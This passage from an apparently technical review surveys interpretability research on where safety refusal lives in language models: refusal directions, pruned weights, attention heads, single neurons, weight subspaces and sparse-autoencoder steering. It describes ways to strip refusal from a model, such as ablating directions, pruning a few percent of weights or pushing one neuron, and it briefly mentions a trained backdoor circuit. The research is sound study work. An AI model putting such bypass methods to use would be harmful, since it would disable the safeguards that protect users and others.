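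LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model than the other two, which may account for some of the difference. A commenter on the post suspected that recent "base" models had received some undisclosed safety training. When this was checked on Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a polite and helpful assistant, though many of those refusals were again claims that it was not able to help. A base model continues text, so some of its refusals may be predictions of what an assistant in a document would write next.

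### Whether the old direction is the new one

If safety training only strengthened an existing mechanism, the direction found in a base model should control the chat model too. Du and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1 8B. They extracted a direction from the base model, from a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and from the final chat model, then used each direction to steer the chat model.

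| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Final chat model | 1% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, and its cosine similarity with the other two was very low. Du and colleagues found the same limited transfer in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models in which Kissane and colleagues had successfully transferred the direction from chat to base.

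These findings are compatible. A direction from a chat model can make a base model refuse because the base model can already turn such a signal into a refusal. The opposite transfer fails because safety training has changed the direction that determines whether the chat model refuses. Another possible reason is that base models refuse only some of the time, so a difference in means from a base model probably captures the topic of a request more than any decision about it.

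Post-training changed the direction for refusal but left the one for truthfulness mostly intact. Du and colleagues extracted a truthfulness direction from true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. The base model's version worked almost as well in the chat model as the chat model's own version did.

### Watching the direction form

Ai2 publishes copies of OLMo-3 from many stages of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could follow how both refusal and moral understanding developed. Reblitz-Richardson measured moral understanding using a three-dimensional subspace that separates moral from neutral text. Early in pretraining, this subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 to its form at the end of pretraining, which later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later training left it there.

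Refusal developed very differently. The base model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.155 with the final refusal direction. Comparable unrelated directions would rarely exceed 0.070, so the resemblance is weak but not a coincidence. Across 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining, the base model's direction stabilized, but its cosine with the final direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Splitting the prompts in half and repeating the measurement gave nearly identical directions, so noise doesn't explain the low cosine.

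*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found the same timing in a series of released OLMo checkpoints. Removing the base model's direction had no useful effect on refusal. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a direction whose removal did affect refusal. That direction changed little in later training stages, although removing it had larger effects there. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that the kind of training also matters, since three training objectives each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from one another's.

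Reblitz-Richardson's measurements also suggest why removing the new direction does so little harm to the model's other abilities. In the base model, activations vary a moderate amount along the early refusal direction. In the finished chat model, the refusal direction is among the 10% of directions along which activations vary least. Safety training seems to have put refusal in a part of the activation space that the rest of the model hardly uses.

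This fits both the detachable view and the timing view, since OLMo-3 learned to refuse late in training. The two views differ on what happens when a model is trained to refuse from the start of pretraining, and none of these studies tested that.

### How much moral knowledge refusal uses

Post-training evidently connects refusal to knowledge already in the model. Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure how much of that knowledge the connection uses, using pairs of closely matched OLMo-3 requests with opposite outcomes. The experiment copied only the part of the activations within the moral subspace from one request to the other, and measured how much of the effect of copying the full activations this reproduced.

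Widening the subspace from 1 dimension to 16 raised the effect on the model's moral judgments from 5% to 66% of the full effect. The effect on refusal leveled off at about 24%. Copying a single direction for harm did at least as well, at 33%. In OLMo-3, then, refusal seems to depend on a rough signal of harm and on much that lies outside the moral subspace, while most of what the model knows about right and wrong has no influence on it. (The experiment had only 42 pairs for refusal, and a confidence interval for the gap between refusal and judgment included zero.)

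The results were different in Llama-3.1 8B, where copying the moral subspace reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgment. Refusal and moral judgment therefore both appear to draw on the same broad knowledge in this model. Removing its refusal direction also cut its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. Arditi and colleagues' benchmarks of general knowledge and arithmetic would not have detected this kind of loss.

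## Refusal in small sets of weights

Removing a direction from a model's activations shows which signal controls refusal, but not which weights produce that signal. Researchers have looked for those weights mainly by deleting or disabling parts of a model that refuses, or by copying weights from a model that refuses into one that doesn't.

### Setting aside the weights that skill needs

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made an early attempt at deletion. They used two Llama 2 chat models and two sets of examples. One set paired harmful requests with refusals, and the other paired ordinary instructions with helpful answers. For each set, they gave every weight w an importance score:

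score = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

Here L is the model's loss on the response, and ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss changes as w changes. Setting w to zero changes w by −w, so the product of w and ∂L/∂w estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were removed. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01.

A weight can score highly on refusals just because the model needs it to write English. Wei and colleagues therefore used a set difference, keeping the weights that ranked near the top for safety but not for utility, their word for general capability.

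Their second method works on ranks. For each weight matrix W, they found the output directions that matter most when the model refuses, and those that matter most when it follows ordinary instructions. If Πˢ projects onto the safety directions and Πᵘ onto the utility directions, the part to remove is

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

Suppose that a matrix's output is (3, 4), the main safety direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the main utility direction is (1, 0). The whole output lies along the safety direction, so deleting everything along that direction would leave (0, 0). This would remove the 3 along the utility direction, which the model needs for ordinary instructions. The formula excludes that part from the deletion, so it subtracts only (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0).

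Both methods found small regions. When the researchers deleted less than 3% of the weights, the smaller model stopped refusing nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six tests of reading, reasoning and common sense started at 0.58 and stayed above 0.5. Deleting about 2.5% of the ranks also broke refusal. In one such case the model stopped refusing 71% of the requests in ordinary use, with accuracy still at 0.58. (The only check was for stock refusal phrases.)

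When Wei and colleagues skipped the step that protects utility, removing the weights with the highest safety scores ended refusal but cut accuracy to about 0.35. Removing only the top safety rank, out of 4,096, cut it to 0.38. Three of the six tests offer two possible answers and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. At either score, the model had essentially lost the ability to do the tests.

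### Why one study supports both sides

Refusing a request takes much the same reading and writing skills as answering it, so the weights that matter most for refusing are often weights that matter for everything the model does. But the choice between refusing and answering can depend on a much smaller set of weights. Refusal is separable from general capability in the sense that the model can lose these weights and still write good English.

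Removing these weights does little harm to general capability partly because the method spares the weights that matter most for it. Wei and colleagues also searched over many cutoffs for the best trade-offs between removing refusal and keeping capability. That is reasonable for testing separability, which requires that *some* change remove refusal with little loss of capability. But it doesn't show that all of the machinery for refusing is in the 3% of weights.

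An accuracy of 0.50 is also a lenient minimum. Guessing would score 0.375, so a fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would remove about two fifths of the model's accuracy above chance. The case that stayed at 0.58 is much better evidence of separability than the cases near 0.50.

Adapters of very low rank can undo refusal training, just as they can induce broader misconduct. Fine-tuning can override refusal without changing the weights that originally produced it. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety, about half of the model, ordinary fine-tuning could still remove refusal. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old ones.

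### Whether the region stays put

If a model has a real safety region, researchers should find roughly the same one whichever harmful requests they use. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this for Wei and colculleagues' scores and three other methods, mostly with ten sets of requests each. They measured overlap as the number of weights in all the regions divided by the number in at least one.

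For most methods and models, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell when the researchers excluded utility weights, in one Llama 2 case from 0.29 to 0.18. They could not reproduce the claim, made for one method, that safety is located in particular layers.

An overlap of 0.18 is far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would almost never have a weight in common. There seems to be a shared core, but most of the isolated region changes with the data. Li and colleagues conclude that either a well-defined safety region doesn't exist or current methods can't reliably find it. Many different small sets of weights may also each be able to control refusal, in which case finding one set would be weak evidence that refusal is located there.

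### Copying refusal into another model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matched models without that training, then checked how much refusal transferred. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B, trained on about 15,000 safety examples, and the DeepSeek reasoning model it came from. The other was Llama-3.1 8B and a safety-trained relative.

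The test used 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks, all of which the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. The number of refusals restored on each benchmark should therefore range from about zero when nothing is copied to about 30 when everything is copied.

| Benchmark | RealSafe pair: MLP weights | RealSafe pair: attention weights | Llama pair: MLP weights | Llama pair: attention weights |
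|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 19 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| SGXSTest | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

MLP weights restored more refusals than attention weights in every comparison, but they also outnumber attention weights by about seven to one in the RealSafe pair and four to one in the Llama pair. Adjusted for the number of weights, the RealSafe results don't show that refusal is concentrated in the MLPs.

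On SGXSTest in the RealSafe pair, MLP weights alone restored 17 of the 30 refusals and attention weights alone restored 2, so at least 11 needed both.

Zong and colleagues then split the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. Starting from the model without safety training, they repeatedly added whichever block restored the most refusals. The block with layers 8 to 11 was added first in all six searches (two model pairs on three benchmarks). They take this as evidence that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network.

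The margins were tiny, though. This block won four of the searches by a single refusal and tied on refusals in the other two, which it won on a count of other safe answers. In the Llama pair's searches, it restored only two, zero and one refusals. Winning all six by luck would be very unlikely if the searches were independent, but they share models and methods. In a larger check on the RealSafe pair, with 100 harmful prompts, the block came first again, by 13 refusals to 11.

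The results are less clear for larger parts of the network. In the same check, copying the second half of the layers restored 44 refusals, while copying the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, restored 24. In the Llama pair, copying the first half did better on two benchmarks and tied on the third.

In five of the six searches, adding a block reduced refusal at least once. On TwinPrompt, for example, the RealSafe hybrid went from 7 refusals with one block to 24 with six, then dropped to 19 with all seven. In the Llama pair, copying the eight blocks one at a time restored only 3 TwinPrompt refusals, but copying them together restored 21. Those weights act jointly, which is hard to reconcile with a compact location for refusal.

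In the RealSafe pair, copying all the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The MLP hybrid declined 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, while the attention hybrid declined none. In the larger check, the MLP hybrid refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts and 33 of 100 harmless ones. The Llama hybrid declined no harmless TwinPrompt requests, but there were only five.

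### What 30 prompts and two pairs can show

With 30 prompts, 19 refusals are compatible with a true refusal rate of roughly 46% to 78%, and 5 refusals with a rate of roughly 7% to 34%. Thirty prompts are enough to distinguish the MLP hybrid from the attention hybrid, but far too few to rank blocks that differ by one refusal.

Zong and colleagues kept only prompts on which the two models in a pair disagreed, and the 100-prompt check used the same filter. This makes the effect of safety training easier to see, but the percentages don't describe how a hybrid would treat ordinary prompts. Zong and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters can't establish a general rule about depth.

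Comparing the two Llama models may not isolate the effect of safety training. Zong and colleagues describe the safety-trained model as a fine-tuned version of Llama's instruct variant, but list the other simply as Llama-3.1 8B. If the other is the base model, the two also differ in the ordinary training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Copying weights from the safety-trained model into another model tests whether those weights are sufficient for refusal, but not whether the safety-trained model needs them. The study also didn't measure the hybr
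ids' general skills. It therefore provides evidence about where refusal is located in the weights, but much weaker evidence about whether refusal can be separated from general capability.

### A few attention heads

Other researchers have traced refusal to a few attention heads. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled one head at a time in a Llama 2 chat model that has 1,024. Disabling the most important head for each request raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 4% to 64%. Disabling safety heads did little harm to the model's performance on five other tasks.

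The disabled head in that experiment still produced an output, but it attended equally to every earlier token, so its output was just an average over them. The researchers also tried shrinking the output of heads almost to zero. When they chose the heads using a whole dataset, this raised the attack success rate by at most 3 percentage points. The two methods also picked out almost entirely different heads. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) likewise found that silencing up to 20 safety heads flipped at most one refusal in each of three models. These results suggest that misleading output from one head can disrupt refusal more than the loss of a few heads.

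Zhou and colleagues also replaced the chat model's attention weights with the base model's, and the model remained nearly as safe. Attention weights similarly had little effect in Zong and colleagues' hybrids. The relevant heads may largely come from pretraining, and safety training may change how the rest of the network uses them.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, got a stronger effect from silencing heads, but they silenced more of them and chose them separately for each prompt. With 50 heads silenced, Llama 3 gave a harmful answer it had previously refused to give. With more than 100 silenced, an older Qwen model often said it didn't understand the question, so by then the damage clearly extended beyond refusal.

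These studies disagree about which layers contain safety heads. Huang and colleagues found them mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found them mainly in early ones. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) also places the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small group of heads in reasoning models works against refusal. Each study defines a safety head differently, which may partly explain the disagreement.

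Further training can spread refusal across more attention heads with little loss of capability. Huang and colleagues gave their models more safety training while randomly switching off half of the heads. Afterward, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers silenced heads. Llama 3's score on MMLU fell from 65.0 to 63.8, and its score on GSM8K didn't change. This suggests that refusal is concentrated in a few heads in ordinary chat models probably partly because of how developers trained them.

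### From thousands of neurons to one

In this research, a neuron is usually one unit inside an MLP. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons before and after safety training in three models. The researchers then ran the less safe version of each model while replacing the activations of selected neurons with those from the safer version. Doing this for about 20,000 neurons, or roughly 5% of the total, recovered 90% of the safety improvement, while random sets of the same size had no effect. However, their safety training could only rescale activity in the MLPs, so it isn't surprising that they found the change there.

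Chen and colleagues found that the neurons for safety overlapped heavily with those for helpfulness, but much less with those for reasoning. When they gave the neurons shared by safety and helpfulness the activations of a model trained for helpfulness, a safety-trained model became more helpful and less safe. The reverse swap made a helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. In these results, refusal looks much easier to separate from reasoning than from helpfulness.

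In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) changed the activation of one neuron in each of seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The models then answered about 92% of harmful requests on average, close to the 93% they answered under directional ablation. A crude version of the change lowered MMLU scores by an average of 8.8 points, and by 18.2 points in Llama-3.1 70B. A version that adapted to each prompt lowered them by only 0.6 points on average. In the four base models they checked, the same neurons already largely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

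Kazemi and colleagues pushed the neuron's activation well beyond its usual range, in the direction opposite to the one that harmful prompts produce, rather than just switching it off. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so this is a form of steering. In one model, pushing any one of three different neurons worked. Each can be used to control refusal, but none is the whole mechanism.

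In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest circuit behind a behavior by training on-off switches for a model's components. The refusal circuit contained 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of neurons. Removing it raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9% and preserved 92.1% of general capability. They also searched for the circuit behind a backdoor, a bad behavior that they had deliberately trained into a model and that only a particular trigger sets off. Removing that circuit preserved more than 99% of general capability. A planted backdoor is a very clear case of an add-on, and by this measure refusal was considerably harder to separate from general capability.

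## Evidence that safety and general skill share weights

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied the whole change that alignment training made to a model's weights, whereas most studies of refusal search for the smallest part of a network that controls the behavior. They tested whether the largest components of this change were specific to safety. They concluded that these components serve general learning, and that safety is entangled with it.

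Some proposed defenses depend on safety having its own subspace in the weights. A company could then let customers fine-tune a model while blocking any change to that subspace. If skills use the same subspace, blocking those changes would also stop the model from learning.

### The largest directions of a weight change

Let W₀ be the base model's weights and W_A the aligned model's. The alignment update is the difference between them:

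Δ_A = W_A − W₀

Ponkshe and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to each matrix in this update. This writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each with its own direction, ordered from largest to smallest. The first k directions capture as much of the update as any k directions can. If U is the matrix with those directions as its columns, then P = UUᵀ projects onto the subspace they span.

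The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned model again, which produced a second update, Δ_T. The product PΔ_T is the part of the new learning that lies along alignment's top directions, and (I − P)Δ_T is the rest. The energy-kept ratio measures how large the first part is:

E = ‖PΔ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖²

Here ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Suppose alignment's top direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the new update is (5, 0). The part of the update along that direction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), whose squared entries add up to 9. The full update's squared entries add up to 25, so the ratio is 9/25 = 0.36.

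The study used five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. To produce a useful update, the researchers trained each model on 20,000 math word problems and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. To produce a harmful one, they trained it on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored the model's replies to the harmful requests in AdvBench from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that alignment's top directions held about as much of the harmful update as of the math update. The energy-kept ratio rose steadily with the number of directions, at much the same rate for both updates, and random subspaces of the same size gave similar ratios. Harmful training undoes safety, so if the top directions were a safety subspace, they should have held more of the harmful update.

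The top directions did affect behavior more than random ones. The table shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained when the researchers kept only the part of the update that lay in half of the possible directions.

| Model | Math gain, top directions | Math gain, random directions | Rise in harm, top directions | Rise in harm, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
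| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, for example, full training on math raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.61. Keeping only the top half of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.55, which preserves 57% of the gain.

The top directions beat random ones in every model, for math and for harm. Ponkshe and colleagues take this to mean that any change to the weights along the top directions has a large effect on behavior, good or bad. The average advantage over random directions is about 12 percentage points for math and 24 for harm, so the top directions may matter somewhat more for safety. This is weak evidence, because in three of the models the math advantage comes from a difference of about 13 questions on GSM8K, which is within sampling error.

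The next experiment was closer to a practical defense. The researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update that lay along alignment's top directions. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen faster if the harmful learning were concentrated in those directions. Removing the top directions reduced math accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, so a defender would have done better removing random directions.

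Alignment training teaches a model much more than safety, so its largest directions are unsurprisingly general. To isolate safety, Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models only on answers labeled safe and report the same pattern. But that training made the models only slightly safer. Llama-2 7B's harm score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat version scores 1.74. These results are therefore weak evidence about models that reliably refuse.

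### Which updates resemble each other

Safety might still have a subspace somewhere other than alignment's top directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates in pairs. For each update they took the fewest directions that accounted for a chosen share of its energy, then calculated

overlap = ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / min(kᵥ, k_w)

The columns of Qᵥ and Q_w are the two sets of directions, and kᵥ and k_w are the number of directions in each. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. If each set has one direction, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them. For random subspaces in d dimensions, the expected overlap is the larger of kᵥ and k_w divided by d.

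If alignment and harmful training both worked through the same safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly even though they have opposite effects on safety, because subspace overlap doesn't depend on which way an update pushes along a direction. Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. The most similar pair was usually the math and harmful updates.

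That similarity may partly come from how the updates were trained. The math and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same short fine-tuning recipe, whereas the alignment update came from a company's much longer post-training. Differences in training don't so easily explain the results for the models trained only on safe answers. All three updates used the same recipe there, yet the safety update overlapped much more with the math update than with the harmful one.

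### Safety regions that depend on the data

Li and colleagues compared the safety regions that different datasets produce and also found signs of entanglement. Earlier studies had checked to some extent that changing a safety region changes safety behavior and leaves other abilities intact, but they had not checked whether different datasets lead to the same region.

The table gives the overlap before and after excluding the components that mattered most for ordinary instructions. Overlap is the number of components found with all ten datasets divided by the number found with at least one.

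| What the method selects | Overlap across ten datasets | Overlap after excluding utility components |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by effect on the model's loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, by effect on a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Low-rank adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The drop in the last column is the most useful result on entanglement. Excluding utility components lowers the overlap only if they make up a larger share of the components found with every one of the ten datasets than of those found with at least one. So the most stable part of each supposed safety region was also the part most involved in ordinary tasks.

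The remaining weights vary with the kind of harm in the data. When each dataset covered a single category, such as drugs or cybercrime, datasets with more similar content gave more similar sets of weights, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For neurons, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

Similar data can also make a region look more stable than it is. Nine of the ten datasets came from one source. In a test on Llama 3's neurons, adding the last of those nine reduced the overlap by only 3.3%. When the researchers instead added the dataset from the other source last, the overlap fell by 23.7%.

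Li and colleagues suggest that safety may depend on different components for different inputs, or that other neurons may take over when someone freezes the ones a method has found. They don't conclude that safety regions are useless for controlling a model.

### Why a single refusal direction can still exist

These findings don't contradict the work of Arditi and colleagues, who controlled refusal with one direction, because the two groups studied different things. A refusal direction is a feature of a finished model's activations, whereas the top directions of a weight update are the largest changes that training made, whatever their purpose. A small change in the weights can have a large effect on refusal, even though most of a larger change may be unrelated to it.

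Ponkshe and colleagues say their results are compatible with a refusal direction, but they reject the stronger claim that a model has a stable, safety-specific subspace that someone can edit without affecting learned skills. Controlling refusal in one model on one set of prompts doesn't establish that such a subspace exists.

They also directly compared activations on 5,000 math problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts each. The two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the math problems. This result is also compatible with a refusal direction, because the overlap measure ranks directions by energy and can miss a small but consistent difference.

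Suppose activations have three components. On both harmful and harmless prompts, the first is equally likely to be 10 or −10, and the second 8 or −8. The third is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. On harmful prompts, the average squares of the components are 100, 64 and 1, so the first two hold 99.4% of the energy. If the overlap measure keeps enough directions to capture 99% of the energy, it will keep only the first two for both kinds of prompt and give an overlap of 1, the maximum. But the difference between the average activations is (0, 0, 1), a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly.

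Real refusal directions may be a little like this, since OLMo-3's activations vary unusually little along its refusal direction.

In the weights, Wei and colleagues could separate refusal from general abilities only after setting aside what ordinary instructions needed. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't include a step like that, so their top directions could have mixed a smaller safety component with a much larger general one. They also tested only linear subspaces, a limitation they acknowledge. Failing to find a separate safety subspace with these methods is evidence against a large and obvious one, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

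Other researchers have found that safety training changes a model's weights along only a few directions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different refusal examples push the weights in almost the same direction, so a single example can replace a whole batch. *LSSF* (2026) describes a defense that adds a low-rank safety component back into a model after fine-tuning has weakened its safety. Both results could hold in a model whose safety and general skill are entangled, because those few directions might also matter for other skills.

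### Turning up refusal features

Researchers can look for mechanisms that safety and general skill share by using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Each feature has its own direction in the original space, and researchers can turn it up or down while the model runs. If refusal has its own feature, turning it up should make the model refuse more without affecting its other abilities.

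In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, that was active while the model refused a harmful request. They then held that feature at a fixed high value on every prompt.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unchanged | Moderate setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
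| Safe prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The refusal rates are for one of the study's two sets of prompts. Over-refusal doesn't explain the lower benchmark scores, because the researchers found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question. It got more questions wrong in every broad subject area of MMLU, including mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with its GSM8K score falling from 78.9% to 60.7%.

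When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature, benchmark scores fell, but much of the damage probably came from forcing a feature to a high value on every input. Scores sometimes fell even further when they amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which has no special connection with safety. With that feature amplified, the model also claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The drop from amplifying refusal is therefore weaker evidence that refusal and reasoning share features than it would be without this comparison.

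In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models and found that steering was rarely clean. It often disturbed unrelated features or had inconsistent effects across contexts. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor of these side effects was how much other features' directions crowded the feature's own, as the geometry of steering would suggest.

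In one model, the loss of math skill from added caution depended heavily on the method used. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, made Gemma-2-9B more cautious either by turning up many sparse refusal features or by adding a single ordinary refusal direction of the kind that Arditi and colleagues used. The model originally complied with 91% of harmful prompts. Reducing this to 30% lowered its GSM8K math score by 19 percentage points with the sparse features, but by only about 3 with the single direction. If refusal and arithmetic were inseparable in this model, the single direction should have caused a large drop too.

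Better methods have also reduced the loss of general capability from steering with sparse features. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that a redesigned autoencoder improves safety while lowering MMLU scores less than conventional ones do. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suppressed features that supported harmful answers in Qwen3.5-4B and amplified features for refusal. Harmful replies to disguised requests fell from 90% to 26%, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 50.0% to 45.4%. When steering was applied only to prompts that looked risky, accuracy returned to 49.9% with almost the same gain in safety. This selective steering is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the features are separate from general skill, because the model answered most benchmark questions without steering.

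In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that safety can increase without a loss of knowledge. They chose features by comparing the same harmful request with and without the added text attackers use to get around refusal. Steering those features made four models much safer and left MMLU almost unchanged, but the models' ability to follow instructions fell roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that safety neurons overlap more with helpfulness than with reasoning. If safety shares parts of the network with any general skill, following instructions is a likely candidate, because refusing means not doing what a user asks.

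## How many dimensions refusal occupies

Arditi and colleagues could turn refusal on and off with one direction, which suggests that refusal is one-dimensional. Since then, researchers have found several directions that can each do this, different directions for different reasons to refuse, and refusals that even five directions together don't control. They have also found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. The number of dimensions matters for separability because removing more of the activation space seems more likely to remove something that other skills depend on.

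### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization to look for refusal directions instead of subtracting one average from another. They looked for directions that cause refusals when added and stop them when removed, without changing the model's answers to harmless requests. They then looked for whole regions of such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

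These regions have the shape of cones. If b₁ to b_N are perpendicular directions, the cone contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), for example, the cone contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0). Adding either b₁ or b₂ increases refusal, so a mixture that subtracts one of them would partly work against itself.

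Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. As the number of dimensions increased, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and in the Qwen family performance declined faster in smaller models.

Perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers, so they aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. When researchers ablated either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations in later layers also lined up less with the other one.

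Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction in any layer. The researchers found several directions that nearly met this standard and still controlled refusal, although the effect weakened as they searched for more. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these directions together stopped more refusals than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

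A simpler arrangement would produce much the same results. Suppose a model adds two signals and refuses if the total is more than 8. For a harmful request, each signal is 6, so the total is 12 and the model refuses. Removing either signal leaves 6, and the model answers. For a harmless request, each signal is 1, and adding 7 to either one brings the total to 9, so the model refuses. Each signal passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency, and neither affects the other, but the model makes only one decision.

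Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, provide some evidence for a shared mechanism. In two small models, they compared three refusal vectors that they had obtained in different ways. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers then traced the connections that carried each vector's effect through the later layers. Roughly a tenth of these connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, and the connections that worked for one vector also worked for the others. Random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10%. (All three vectors entered at the same layer, so a vector added elsewhere might take a different route.)

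### Different reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests that are unclear or that they can't carry out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and over-refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for unclear or impossible requests.

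Steering along these different directions had almost the same effect. The researchers tested this on 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model got exactly half of each group wrong.

| Direction added to Gemma 2 9B | Refused, of prompts it should refuse | Refused, of prompts it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Help with crime | 100% | 100% |
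| Unqualified advice | 100% | 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100% | 97% |
| Requests beyond its abilities | 98% | 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% |

At these strengths the model refuses nearly everything, so the table can't show small differences between directions. But the two refusal rates also rose together at weaker settings, somewhat more gradually for most of the categories unrelated to safety. None of the directions made the model better at choosing what to refuse. They mostly changed the wording. One made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

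Ablation distinguished the categories better. In Gemma, no direction from a single category stopped more than about 14% of refusals across the mixed test set. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81%, and it stopped 70% and 87% in the study's other two models. Since the mixed direction is also a single direction, the others may have done poorly because of the prompts used to compute them, rather than because controlling refusal requires more than one dimension. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers also found a small core of features that many categories share and a long tail of features for particular subjects and styles.

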